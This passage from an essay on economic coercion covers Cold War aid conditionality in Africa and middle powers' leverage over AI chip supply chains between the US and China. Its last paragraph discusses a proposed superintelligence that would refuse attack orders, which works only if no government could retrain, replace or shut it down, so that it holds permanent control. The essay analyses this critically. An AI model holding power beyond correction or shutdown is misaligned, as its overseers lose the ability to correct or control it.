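Clayton and colleagues are more hopeful about selective protection. The last few percentage points of control matter most, so they estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want, with little fragmentation, by diversifying the supply of a few key inputs. Their model doesn't support protecting every industry. Where a firm's choices affect neither prices nor other firms' productivity, the government's best policy against coercion is to do nothing, because the firm already has every reason to prepare the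 best alternative it can.

### Rival patrons during the Cold War

These calculations include only one hegemon. A second could protect small states much as the second lord protected the farming family. Suppose a country would earn 100 in one great power's trading network, 90 in its rival's and 40 alone, and that admitting it costs neither power anything. If the rival would admit the country without demands, the first power can demand at most 10. If the two powers agree that the country belongs to the first, the limit rises to 60, as it would be with no rival.

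During the Cold War, many governments could leave one superpower for the other. Somalia, for example, was a Soviet client until 1977, when the Soviet Union backed its enemy Ethiopia. Somalia expelled the Soviet advisers and later received American aid. The option to leave helps a client only if the patron would lose something when the client left, and both superpowers thought they would.

In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, Dunning (2004) asks how Cold War rivalry affected Western demands for democracy in Africa. Suppose a Western donor gives a ruler 20 a year and wants him to hold free elections, which would leave him 15 worse off. He would hold them if he believed he would otherwise lose the aid. But if his support against the Soviet Union is worth 30 to the donor, ending the aid would save the donor 20 and lose it support worth 30. The ruler knows this and ignores the demand. Once the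 Soviet Union is gone, his support may be worth only 5. The donor would then gain 15 by ending the aid, so the ruler has to take the threat seriously.

Dunning reanalysed an earlier study that had found a small positive effect of aid on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, and found the effect only in the years after the Cold War. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi's government agreed to legalise opposition parties in December 1991, the month after Western donors suspended new aid. Moi won the election that followed, so rulers who made concessions did not always lose office.

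Comparing two periods cannot establish that the loss of a rival patron caused the change, because much else happened in Africa around 1990, including debt crises and popular protests. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) helps by also comparing countries within the later period. Using data for 1973 to 2010, it reports that countries receiving more aid were on average less likely to become democratic during the Cold War but not afterwards. In the later period, autocrats whose countries were especially important strategically could still use aid to resist change. This fits Dunning's explanation well, since donors remained reluctant to abandon clients they still needed.

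Another possible explanation is that donors began to watch their money more closely. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) argues that closer monitoring left African rulers with less to give their supporters and forced them to concede political rights to their opponents. The two explanations are compatible, because a ruler who could turn to Moscow had less reason to let Western officials inspect his accounts.

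Mkandawire (2010) gives a darker view of what African countries lost when they could no longer play one donor against another. These countries were deep in debt, earned less from their exports and had lost access to private lenders. Donors could now impose the "Washington Consensus", a programme of privatisation, free trade and tight budgets. A country might therefore gain competitive elections while its government lost control over much of what voters cared about.

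Competition between the superpowers protected client governments from their patrons, but it did not protect people from those governments. Mobutu Sese Seko robbed Zaire for decades with American support, and his value as an ally helped him resist pressure for reform. He could choose a different patron, an option the people he ruled did not have. The end of the rivalry gave donors more power over client governments, and whether this helped ordinary people depended on whether donors used it to demand elections or harmful policies.

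### Middle powers between the United States and China

Clayton and colleagues write that China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have used economic threats much more than their predecessors did. They suggest that both governments have become less committed to the old international rules, and that finance and information technology, in which size brings large advantages, have become more important. Many countries have responded by reconsidering how much they want to depend on either power. The Lowy Institute's *Hirschman's warning* (2025) describes analysts returning to Hirschman's 1945 book to make sense of Trump's tariffs.

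A state benefits less from having two great powers to choose from when one punishes it for approaching the other. In January 2026, Canada agreed to admit a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, and China agreed to reduce its duties on Canadian canola. Trump then threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Canada replied that it was not seeking a free-trade agreement with Beijing. Southern planters used enticement laws to fine rivals who hired their workers, but a great power can often threaten the client state itself.

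A middle power is in a stronger position if it controls something both sides need. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues that when a few suppliers control the inputs to a technology used across the whole economy, their economic power tends to last. Several of these inputs come from outside the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

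In 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a plan for using this leverage. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and fears that the United States could then produce almost all of the world's output. Allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have little influence over how the United States treated them. Forethought sees an early sign of this danger in developments around Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

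The plan relies on American uncertainty about beating China. The allies would keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment, and would give it diplomatic and military support. In return, they would demand the same commercial access to AI that American companies have, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China in exchange for Chinese AI. They would also host data centres, invest in AI companies and become large customers, so that the United States would lose more by abandoning them.

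Forethought thinks access to AI might be enough to keep the middle powers prosperous. AI creates economic value only when people combine it with factories, skilled workers and business relationships, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, the owners of those inputs may keep much of the gain. This argument holds only if the companies keep competing and AI still requires inputs that the middle powers have.

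Forethought admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what politicians would now consider. It would also invite a response from the United States, which could withdraw military protection, AI and dollar payments together. Combined threats of this kind give a hegemon the most power. Control over the inputs is also shared. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources built in California, and American pressure has already led the Dutch government to restrict the company's sales to China.

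The allies may also fail to act together. One of Forethought's readers asked whether they would remain a bloc or make separate deals with the United States. Each would like the others to threaten to leave while it stayed on good terms with Washington. If the United States offered Japan excellent access in return for its loyalty, South Korea's threat would become less effective. Another reader doubted that most middle powers could build data centres on the scale the plan needs.

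The hardest problem is that the allies may lose their leverage once they have handed over what the United States needs. Suppose American access to their equipment is worth 40 a year during the race with China but only 5 after the United States has superintelligence and can build its own. If promising the allies continued access to AI costs the United States 10 a year, the promise is worth keeping during the race but not afterwards. Forethought suggests that the allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. But a government might use such a switch by mistake or in a crisis unrelated to AI access, and the United States has an obvious reason to refuse one.

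As a backup, the allies would press for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought thinks the United States might accept this limit in exchange for the allies' cooperation, because it could still grow much richer than them. The limit would be reliable only if no American government could retrain the system, replace it or destroy it by force, so the United States would have to give the system permanent control over much of its military and political power. Other countries would also have to verify that nobody could take that control back, a task Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.
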